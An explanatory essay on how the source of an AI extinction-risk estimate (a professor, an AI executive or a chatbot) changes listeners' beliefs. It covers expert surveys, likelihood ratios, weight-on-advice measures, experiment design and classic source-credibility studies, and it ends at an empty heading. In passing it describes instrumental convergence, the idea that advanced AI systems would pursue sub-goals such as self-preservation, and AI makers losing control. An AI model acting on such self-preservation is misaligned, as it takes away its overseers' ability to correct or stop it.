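# How the source of an AI risk estimate, human or machine, changes what people believe

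## Why the source of a risk estimate matters

Someone could encounter the claim that "there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction this century" in a lecture by a computer science professor, an interview given by the chief executive of an AI company, or a chatbot's reply to a question. Should they respond the same way in each case, and if not, which facts about the source should make the difference?

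Numbers like this one long circulated mainly among people who build or study AI. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, also signed it. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the percentages reached a general audience.

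### Why weather forecasts are easier

A meteorologist announces a 10% chance of rain dozens of times a year, and anyone with the records can count how many of those days were wet. If about one in ten was, the meteorologist is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Listeners can then use the forecasts without thinking much about the meteorologist's degrees, employer or tone of voice.

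Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Waiting would also do little to show whose estimate is better. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If humanity survives to 2100, the first person will have given that outcome a probability of 99% and the second 90%, so survival favours the first estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

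In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to numerical estimates of AI risk because, she argues, a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Some people who give estimates concede much of her point. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has put the risk at 10–20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. In September 2026 he said 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

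AI risk estimates rest on arguments about how fast AI systems will improve and whether their makers can keep control of them, rather than on frequencies. Few listeners can check these arguments, and often the estimate comes without any. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, criticized an expert survey for not requiring respondents to justify their predictions. He doubted that most of them had done a careful risk analysis. A listener who can't inspect a track record or any reasoning has little to judge an estimate by except its source.

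### Four figures of about 10%

A risk estimate is a stated probability that a specified harm will happen by a specified date. Much of what newspapers print doesn't meet this definition. The usual shorthand is p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which specifies neither the harm nor the date. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

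Four recent figures show how much this matters, because a headline could shorten every one of them to "10%".

The first comes from the newest large survey of AI researchers. The research group behind AI Impacts' *FAQ* has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but released the results only in September 2026, so even the newest survey lags behind events. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the median answer as 10% and the mean as 18.3%.

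A second figure comes from a standing panel of AI experts, which answered questions in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The third is the personal estimate of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. He posted it during the September argument, and it appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The last, from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is the joint work of 272 experts.

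| Who gave the figure | Figure | Harm | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher | 10% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None |
| Median panel expert | 10% | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | AI progress by 2030 is rapid |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | None stated |
| 272 experts, mean for each type of risk | 10% or more for 18 of 24 types | A catastrophe, such as over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in damage | 2030 | Nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards |

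A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count only in the last row. A permanent takeover by AI systems that left everyone alive would count in the first row but not in the second or third. The conditions matter as much as the harms. The panel's median expert gives 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, so a journalist who leaves out the condition can make that expert's estimate seem five times as high.

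These details get lost when people repeat an estimate. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a campaigner from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligent AI, relays the researchers' median as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question includes outcomes that people survive, and it doesn't specify that we keep building the technology. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article contains a smaller error. It changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

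### How far the human estimates spread

People also disagree widely when asked the same question. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, according to the quartiles Hanania reproduces in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 70%.

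Well-known individuals' estimates differ even more, though they are not all answering the same question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, at less than 0.01%. It lists Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, at 20% and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10–25%.

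Risk estimates vary widely depending on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the 2023 survey question, the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with the researchers' median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changed wording, a different answer format and two more years of AI progress. Professional researchers also disagree with each other. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one Swedish university said 60–80%, others called the risk low, and a third group thought too little is known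 to give a number.

The large surveys are better than these snapshots, but they also have problems. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names.

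*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the previous round, which covered 2,778 researchers and met sharper criticism. Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many questions took the doomer's point of view. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with extinction risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in Scientific American that the world should have at least one survey of whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously.

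That is a reasonable defence of the survey as a record of opinion, but it does not make the median a measurement of the risk. The median doubled between the two rounds, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People probably answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

Hanania's rule of thumb is that non-experts can usually trust an expert consensus, but there is none on AI risk. So a listener's estimate of that risk depends heavily on whom they choose to believe.

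### Expertise and trustworthiness

Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy an audience thinks a source is. A source is expert if it is in a position to know, and trustworthy if its statements reflect what it knows. The audience can misjudge either quality.

It is not clear what expertise on extinction from AI would consist of. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is a basic argument in the field, that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. The respondents who were least worried were also the least familiar with such concepts.

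Worried people may read more about the subject, so it would be hasty to conclude that knowledge produces worry. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning itself. The sample was small, and about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. A good forecasting record is a different qualification from subject knowledge, and Kauk cites a 2023 tournament in which the estimates of superforecasters, people with a top record in past forecasting tournaments, differed from those of specialists by roughly a factor of ten.

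Prestige in a neighbouring field also makes a source harder to judge. Klainerman objects that one recent winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, uses the medal's authority to support confident predictions about AI. The objection is partly fair, though Klainerman is also a mathematician giving his view of AI's future.

A source's expertise and trustworthiness often conflict. People inside AI companies see systems that outsiders do not, but those companies also pay them. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* flags a conflict of interest for anyone who leads or co-founded a frontier AI company, and describes this as an observation about professional constraints rather than an accusation of dishonesty. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong,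 a researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further and invites suspicion of herself because an AI lab pays her.

### What a statement is worth as evidence

A small calculation shows how the two parts of credibility work together. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule for using it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

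In this example, a listener starts out believing there is a 2% chance (odds of 1 to 49) that AI will cause human extinction this century. The new evidence is that a particular source has produced the statement that the chance is 10%. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

Suppose the professor has a 60% chance of noticing the signs and becoming alarmed if the catastrophe is coming, and a 20% chance of becoming alarmed if it is not, since experts can misread signs. The professor says the sentence whenever alarmed, and only then. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the odds rise from 1:49 to 3:49, and the listener should move from 2% to about 5.8%.

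The chief executive knows exactly as much as the professor, but also likes the product to sound powerful, and so says the sentence half the time even when not alarmed. If the catastrophe is coming, the probability of hearing the sentence is now 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it is not coming, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The ratio drops to about 1.3 and the listener should stop at about 2.6%. (An executive with commercial reasons to keep quiet would need different numbers.)

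Suppose the chatbot prints the same sentence whether or not the catastrophe is coming. Then the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 2%. This assumption is somewhat realistic, because Kauk, who queried 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%, thinks they probably echo published expert polls. A listener who had never heard of those polls would still learn something from them indirectly, through the chatbot.

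How much the listener learns depends on how much likelier the source was to produce the sentence in one case than in the other. The "10%" in the sentence doesn't directly enter the calculation. Poor expertise brings the 60% and 20% closer together, and poor trustworthiness adds statements that have nothing to do with alarm. Either fault pushes the ratio of the two probabilities towards 1, and at 1 the listener learns nothing from the sentence.

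### Trust, belief and deserved weight

A machine forecast is a probability or other number that a statistical model or an AI system gives for a future event. The term covers both a rainfall model's forecasts, which have years of scored predictions behind them, and a chatbot's figure for human extinction, which nobody can score. People may defer to either. Deference means moving one's own estimate towards a source's estimate because that source gave it, and full deference means adopting it. Someone who checks a source's argument and changes their mind because of it is not deferring.

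How much people say they trust a source, how far their beliefs move when they hear from it, and how much weight it deserves are different things that are easy to confuse. Imagine that a listener who puts the risk at 2% rates a chatbot's trustworthiness at two out of seven, reads its estimate of 10%, and then gives 6% as their own. The listener has moved halfway to the chatbot's number, but on the assumptions above should not have moved at all. Another listener rates the professor seven out of seven and stays at 2%, when the same assumptions called for a move to 5.8%. Trust ratings alone would have given the wrong idea of how far either listener moved. Measuring that movement would not by itself show that the first listener moved too far and the second not far enough, because that also depends on how much the chatbot and the professor know.

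## Measuring how far a source changes a belief

A source effect is the difference in belief that the named source causes when the message stays the same. To measure it, researchers have to give similar people identical words under different names and compare how much their beliefs change. Watching one person react to one source isn't enough. Someone who moved from 2% to 6% after reading a chatbot's estimate might have moved just as far if a professor had written the same sentence. The number alone might have persuaded them, or they might have thought harder when asked again.

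### The label experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people move further towards a 10% estimate of extinction from AI this century when it comes from a computer science professor than when it comes from a chatbot. The experiment goes like this:

1. Ask everyone for a first estimate, and spell out the harm and the deadline. Without it, a high final answer from someone who was alarmed all along would look like persuasion.
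2. Show everyone the same message, with the same reasons, layout and waiting time. If the professor's version contains a better argument, the experiment tests the argument.
3. Let chance decide who sees which label. People who choose to read professors differ from people who choose to ask chatbots, perhaps in education or in how worried they already are. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly, apart from luck, over the groups that get different labels (the "arms" of the experiment).
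4. Ask for the estimate again, in the same words and the same answer format, so that a change in the question can't pass for a change of mind.
5. Ask who produced the message and whether the person believes that. Otherwise a result of "no difference" could mean that nobody read the label. This question comes last because it can itself make people suspicious.
6. Compare the average movement in the two arms. Both contain whatever movement the number, the argument and the repeated question cause, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

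A group that sees the message without any source shows whether the professor's name raises belief or the chatbot's name lowers it. Another group that reads something unrelated shows how much answers change without the message. This second group matters most when weeks pass between the two estimates, because news can change beliefs in the meantime. The Existential Risk Observatory, which surveys public awareness of extinction risks, suspects that faster AI progress and heavy media coverage caused the latest rise it recorded.

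### Weight on advice

The usual measure of movement is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it. If a reader starts at 2%, sees an estimate of 10% and ends at 4%, the weight is (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25, which means the reader moved a quarter of the way to the estimate.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) offers a way to interpret the weight people give a source. Suppose they average their own estimate with the source's, weighting each in proportion to how precise they think it is. Then a weight of w on the source's estimate means they treat the source as w/(1 − w) times as precise as themselves. At a weight of 0.25, they treat it as a third as precise. A weight of 1, or full deference, would mean treating it as infinitely more precise.

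*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people, who estimated things like rental prices rather than AI risk. The average weight of advice was 0.39. It was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. The difference between low and neutral is uncertain, because it appears in one of the statistical models but Bailey and colleagues treat the two as equal in their discussion.

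People move towards numbers from almost anyone, so the average weight of 0.39 doesn't measure the effect of the source. A closer measure is the gap of 0.16 between well-described and poorly described advisers, though part of that gap comes from comparing different experiments. For a listener who starts at 2% and hears 10%, a difference of 0.16 in weight amounts to about 1.3 percentage points, so the effect researchers are looking for is small if people respond to advice on AI risk as they do to advice on rental prices.

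People may rely more on any source when judging extinction risk than when estimating rental prices, because extinction risk is much more uncertain. With neutral advisers, Bailey and colleagues found that people gave advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones.

Some studies don't ask for a first estimate, because people who have just typed 2% may stick to it to look consistent. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, ran a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which one group saw machine forecasts and a control group did not. They used the control group's answers to estimate what the other group would have believed without the machine forecasts, and inferred that people gave those forecasts an average weight of about 0.14. This method doesn't show how far each person moved,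 and it works only if the two groups would otherwise have given similar forecasts.

### Small probabilities need a second scale

The same movement looks different in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

| Estimate | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 |
| Final | 4% | 1 to 24 | −3.18 |
| Advice | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |

The listener has moved 0.71 of the 1.69 units between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight is about 0.42 instead of 0.25.

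On a log-odds scale, equal steps take equally strong evidence. Going from 2% to 4% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2, while going from 50% to 52% takes a ratio of only about 1.08, although both are moves of two percentage points. A commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* wanted readers to rate arguments in odds for this reason. Doubling the odds takes someone from 50% to about 67%, but someone at 99% only to about 99.5%.

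The gap between the scales grows as the first estimate shrinks. A sceptic who starts at 0.01%, reads an estimate of 10% and ends at 1% now thinks extinction is a hundred times as likely as before. The weight is 0.10 in probabilities and 0.66 in log-odds, so a researcher who reported only the first figure would conclude that the source had little influence.

Log-odds are the better scale for measuring how strongly people treated a statement as evidence, but percentage points may be better for measuring how much more they would pay to prevent the harm, because expected losses grow in proportion to the probability. Researchers shouldn't pick the scale after seeing which one gives the larger effect.

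Many people answer 0%, which has no log-odds, so the researcher has to replace it with a small positive number. If a listener goes from 0% to 2% after reading 10%, replacing the zero with 0.1% gives a weight of 0.64, while 0.5% gives 0.45. It is better to let people answer "less than 1 in 1,000" and to report the results under more than one replacement.

### Where the measure breaks down

When a participant's first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. This will happen often with AI risk, because 10% is a popular answer. Researchers usually drop these participants, who already agreed with the source. Some of them may have become much surer of their 10%, but the formula doesn't measure certainty.

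A starting estimate close to the source's distorts the results more than an exact match does, because it still produces a weight. Someone who starts at 9% and reads an estimate of 10% gets a weight of 3 if they end at 12%, or −4 if they end at 5%. A few people like this can dominate the average of a whole arm.

Researchers commonly set weights outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) did this when measuring how far people adjusted their answer to a savings problem after seeing GPT's. Bailey and colleagues point out that counting movements away from the advice as zero biases the average upwards.

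For warnings about AI, the remedy can hide the main finding. A listener who starts at 5% and distrusts AI companies might hear an executive say 10% and drop to 3%, because they suspect the warning is advertising. The weight is −0.4, but the remedy changes it to 0, the same as for a listener who didn't move at all. If the executive provokes this reaction and the professor doesn't, the remedy shrinks the difference the experiment was meant to find. The safest main result is the change in each arm, final estimate minus first, which requires no division. The weight can be a secondary result.

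Earlier studies reviewed in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* consistently found that people give less weight to advice the further it is from their own view. An experiment in which a professor estimates 10% and a chatbot estimates 30% therefore can't isolate the effect of the source, even if the researcher reports the weight people gave the advice instead of how many percentage points they moved.

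An average weight may also match no individual's behaviour. A mean of 0.4 could arise because everyone moved 40% of the way to the advice, or because 40% of people adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* warns about this, and Himmelstein (2022) found three separate clusters of weights in each of the advice studies he reanalysed. A label might work mostly by changing how many people consider the source at all, which only the full distribution would show.

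### How many people it takes

The wide spread in people's estimates of AI risk makes small differences between arms hard to see. Suppose the final estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points and the true difference between the professor's arm and the chatbot's arm is 2 points. The number of people needed in each arm is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)².

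The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 20 points and a difference of 2 points, n is about 1,570 per arm, or 3,140 people in all. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples n to about 6,280 per arm.

An experiment with 250 people per arm would detect the 2-point difference about one time in five, so a null result would not prove that labels make no difference. The confidence interval gives the range of effects compatible with the result. With 100 people per arm, it extends about 5.5 points either side of the result, so an observed difference of zero is compatible with a source effect large enough to more than double a belief that starts at 4%.

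Small studies also mislead when they find a significant effect. With 100 people per arm, only a difference above about 5.5 points is significant. If the true difference is 2 points, every significant result in the right direction will be at least roughly 2.7 times the true size.

Asking people for a first estimate reduces the sample a study needs, because first estimates explain much of the spread in final ones. If the two have a correlation of 0.8, an analysis that adjusts for the first estimate needs only about 565 people per arm. Without first estimates, the study would need almost three times as many.

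### When people don't believe the label

Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, gave 148 people a coding tutorial in which one language model wrote all the feedback. Two arms saw the feedback labelled as AI, one after five seconds and the other after sixty. The third arm also waited sixty seconds but was told that a human teaching assistant had written the feedback. Of the 50 people in that arm, 23 (46%) didn't believe that a human had written it.

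The main analysis excluded these 23 people. The 27 who remained spent an average of 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, compared with 741 seconds for people who got AI-labelled feedback after the same delay. The difference did not meet the stricter threshold that Morris and Maes had set in advance because they were testing several outcomes.

Leaving out the disbelievers also undoes the random assignment. People who accept that a stranger is reading their code may be more trusting or more enthusiastic than those who don't. The AI arm still includes suspicious people, because it made no false claim that would have led to their exclusion. Morris and Maes found that believers and disbelievers looked similar in age, coding experience and attitudes to AI, but with groups of only 27 and 23, that check could easily miss a real difference.

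The disbelievers wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew their feedback came from AI. Morris and Maes note that this pulls the average for the whole human-labelled arm towards the AI average or below it. So the measured effect of a human label on effort depends on whether the analysis includes the disbelievers.

Participants who disbelieve the label should still be counted. Comparing everyone as assigned measures the effect of attaching the label, which is what a teacher or journalist can do. Researchers who want the effect of a believed label sometimes divide the overall difference by the share of people who believed it. If the groups differ by 1 point and 54% believed the label, that gives about 1.9 points. But the division is valid only if the label has no effect on people who disbelieve it, and the short programs suggest that a disbelieved label can do harm.

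The same experiment shows why the waiting time belongs in the second step. A sixty-second delay led people to write more complex code even though the AI label stayed the same. In a study that compared instant AI feedback with slower human feedback, that improvement would have looked like an effect of the human source.

All of this concerns coding lessons. The 46% may also be unusually high, because the participants had answered questions about AI a day or two earlier. Researchers who study AI risk can avoid much of the problem by using true labels. The median AI researcher in the latest survey and the median language model in Kauk's study both gave 10%. If the two questions match closely enough, an experimenter could show everyone that figure and truthfully attribute it to researchers for one group and to language models for the other.

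### Studies of AI risk messages

The best-known attempts to measure changes in AI risk estimates lack one or more of the six steps. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers the Harvard event, a book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI threatens extinction. He then answered a moderator's questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes before taking questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed a survey both before and after the event.

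The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose among seven bands and the median moved up by only one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

The study had no control group, so the rise could have come from the speaker, the argument, the moderator's questions or the wish to fit in with a room full of worried people. An audience that heard the same argument from another speaker would have shown how much Soares himself contributed, and an audience at an unrelated talk would have shown how much came from answering twice. Soares and the moderator, Greg Kestin, wrote the study, and they acknowledge the social pressure.

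Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the topic, 60% raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. This could mean that newcomers defer more to a confident speaker, or that they were hearing the arguments for the first time. The source matters more if the first explanation is right, but we can't tell from the survey which one is.

An early study, described in the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, had the same weakness and another. In each of its ten surveys, 50 Americans or Dutch people estimated AI risk before and after seeing an article or a video about it. On one of the study's two measures, any increase in a person's estimate counted as an effect, and a decrease counted as no effect. Suppose an article changes nobody's mind, but a fifth of people answer a little higher the second time and a fifth a little lower, because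 they don't remember their first answer. This measure would still count the article as having affected 20% of people.

The average estimate in the study rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This is better evidence because the average also reflects estimates that fell, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of the source. One video featured Elon Musk and another Stephen Hawking, but the items also differed in length and content, so the effect of a famous speaker can't be separated from the effects of those differences.

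Random variation of this sort is easy to find. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. People gave their p(doom), read one of eleven arguments and gave it again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged, and the average rose by about 1.3 points.

People's answers depended on how they entered them. Those who used a slider changed their answers more, both up and down, than those who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot on a slider twice. Those who chose from buttons showing ranges gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. One of the researchers suspects that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Format can have a much larger effect. AI Impacts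 cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" put extinction risk nearly a million times lower. Katja Grace doubts that such an extreme result would replicate.

AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, presented as a reason AI might threaten humanity, that only described AI's contribution to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. In the first, small poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. AI Impacts cut the counterarguments from the main poll.

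The argument from expert opinion ranked last at raising estimates, though with about 45 people per argument, that could be chance. A commenter on the post suggested a simpler explanation. The argument mentioned that experts put perhaps 5% on extinction, and the median participant had started at 11%. Someone who goes from 11% to 8% after reading this has moved halfway to the experts, a weight on advice of 0.5, but is counted as a failure of the argument if the measure is how many people raised their estimates.

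## Weighing a warning from a human source

Long before anyone surveyed the public about AI, psychologists attributed identical messages to different sources to test how the source affects persuasion. The messages were about allergy drugs, submarines and a polluted river, so the numbers don't carry over directly to extinction risk. But the experiments tested how audiences react to a speaker's reputation and to what the speaker could gain or lose by speaking, and people who warn about AI have reputations and usually such a stake too.

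### Trusted and distrusted names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history class a booklet of four topical articles, including one on whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. For the submarine article, some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw the same text attributed to Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In an earlier questionnaire, 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for Pravda. The other three topics had similar pairs of sources. Each article had a version for and a version against, so that neither kind of source always had the better case.

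The students gave their opinions five days before the reading, in what looked like an unrelated national survey, then straight after it, and again four weeks later. Only 61 took part all three times, which left 244 readings to analyse. Hovland and Weiss took the percentage of readings after which a student moved towards the article's position and subtracted the percentage after which a student moved away from it.

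| Topic | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarines | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| Steel shortage | 22.9 | −3.8 |
| Antihistamines | 22.6 | 13.3 |
| Future of cinemas | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| All topics, straight after reading | 23.0 | 6.6 |
| All topics, four weeks later | 12.3 | 14.0 |

Most of the immediate difference comes from two topics, submarines and steel. On cinemas, the distrusted source, a film-gossip columnist, was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*. Each single-topic figure is based on 25 to 36 readings, so that result could be chance, but students may also have thought a gossip columnist knew something about cinemas.

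The students learned almost as much from sources they distrusted as from those they trusted. They answered 84% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 81.5% after a distrusted one. They learned what Pravda had supposedly printed but didn't believe it. Hovland and Weiss had no group that read the articles without a named source, so they couldn't tell whether naming Oppenheimer had raised belief or naming Pravda had lowered it.

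Four weeks later the gap had gone. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, a delayed gain that psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought the students had stopped connecting the content with its source, even if they could still name the source when asked. But among students who had at first disagreed with a distrusted source, the share who remembered its name fell from 93% to 55%.

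Researchers have since found a similar effect with other messages. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people rated product claims as less credible when a label said they came from an advertisement, but the label had much less influence at a later test. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same idea to "disputed" tags on fake news, which may stop working once readers remember the story but forget the tag. Someone who hears a 10% estimate and learns that the speaker sells AI might likewise remember the number but forget the speaker's business. This is less likely when the speaker and the claim are hard to think of separately, as may be true of Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect in such cases.

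*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues that estimated the immediate effect of source credibility at 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. This means that about 60% of the time, a randomly chosen person who heard from a credible source would have been persuaded more than a randomly chosen person who heard from a less credible one.

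For AI risk estimates with a standard deviation of 20 points, that would mean a difference of 7 or 8 points, which is probably too much to expect. Experimenters like to compare sources with very different reputations, such as Oppenheimer and Pravda, and two people who publish AI risk estimates seldom differ that much. The advice experiments that Bailey and colleagues pooled suggested a difference of only about 1.3 points for a listener who starts at 2% and hears 10%.

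A respected name can also have no effect on persuasion, or reduce it. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found circumstances in which the less credible speaker was more persuasive, and their results suggest that the listener's initial opinion matters. One possible explanation is that people who already agree rely on a credible speaker to make the case, but think of their own reasons when a less credible speaker takes their side.

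### Speaking against one's own interest

When a speaker stands to gain from a claim, listeners can explain why the speaker made it without assuming it is true. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes an experiment on this that she ran with Eagly and Chaiken. Participants read about a small town whose main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. Fast changes would put the company's finances at risk, and slow ones might permanently pollute the river. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech taking the environmental side.

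The lawyer's speech was always pro-environment, but the researchers varied his background and his audience. Some participants learned that he had been affiliated with industry, and others that he had been affiliated with environmental groups. He spoke either to company workers or to environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

Participants who knew the lawyer had been an environmentalist thought he was sincere but suspected that he had a lopsided view of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. When he said what his audience wanted to hear, participants judged him insincere and suspected that he was shading his views to please the audience, which Wood calls a reporting bias. Either suspicion made him less persuasive. He was more persuasive if he came from industry and spoke up for the river anyway, or if he told the company's workers that the company should clean up.

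In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 1966, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had a convicted criminal argue for or against giving law enforcement more power. He was more persuasive when he argued for more power. Wood lists this among nine studies in which speakers who took an unexpected side generally seemed more honest and persuaded more people.

Wood notes, though, that some studies failed to find this advantage. In a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but persuaded people just as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. Wood also suspected that the advantage might disappear when a claim is very far from what listeners believe, because they may find any other explanation more plausible than the claim being true. For many people, human extinction within ten years is such a claim.

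Wood's distinction matters for AI because a speaker can lose one bias and keep the other. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning has probably removed most of the suspicion that the warning is insincere. But resigning doesn't remove any bias the researcher may have picked up from years among colleagues who all expect catastrophe.

### Scientists, journalists and news about AI

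Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the source label on claims about AI and energy use rather than extinction. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read good news, that AI could cut the energy used in buildings by about 8% by 2050 and by far more in combination with other policies. Two read bad news, that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. For each message, one group read that it came from scientific research and the other that it came from a recent news article. The fifth group read nothing.

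Everyone then rated how AI would affect the environment, from −100 (negatively) to 100 (positively). The group that had read nothing averaged 8.5. The table shows how much each of the other groups differed from that group.

| Message | Attributed to science | Attributed to the news |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Bad news | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The message shifted people's views by 20 to 30 points, while changing the messenger made a difference of 2 points at most. Brodeur and colleagues also asked about regulation, subsidies, future use of chatbots and several household appliances. They found a messenger effect on only one of these outcomes. Good news from scientists raised the preference for a fridge with AI by 9 points more than good news from the press did (p = 0.036). With so many outcomes tested, this result could easily be chance.

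The thermostat results don't support a source effect, although it is easy to see one in them. Good news from scientists moved people 15 points towards an AI thermostat (p = 0.0004), and the same news from journalists moved them 7 points (p = 0.052), but each of those tests compares a group with the people who read nothing. Testing whether the messenger matters requires comparing the two groups directly, and by that standard Brodeur and colleagues count only the fridge as showing a source effect.

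The planned groups were large enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so an effect as big as Kumkale's average would probably have shown up. But the label was weak. It was a few words in the text that named no one, and even the news version reported scientists' findings. The messages also gave specific figures and a link to the source, so readers may not have cared much who was passing the information on. A bare "10%" gives readers less to go on, so the name attached to it could matter more.

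### Whom people say they trust

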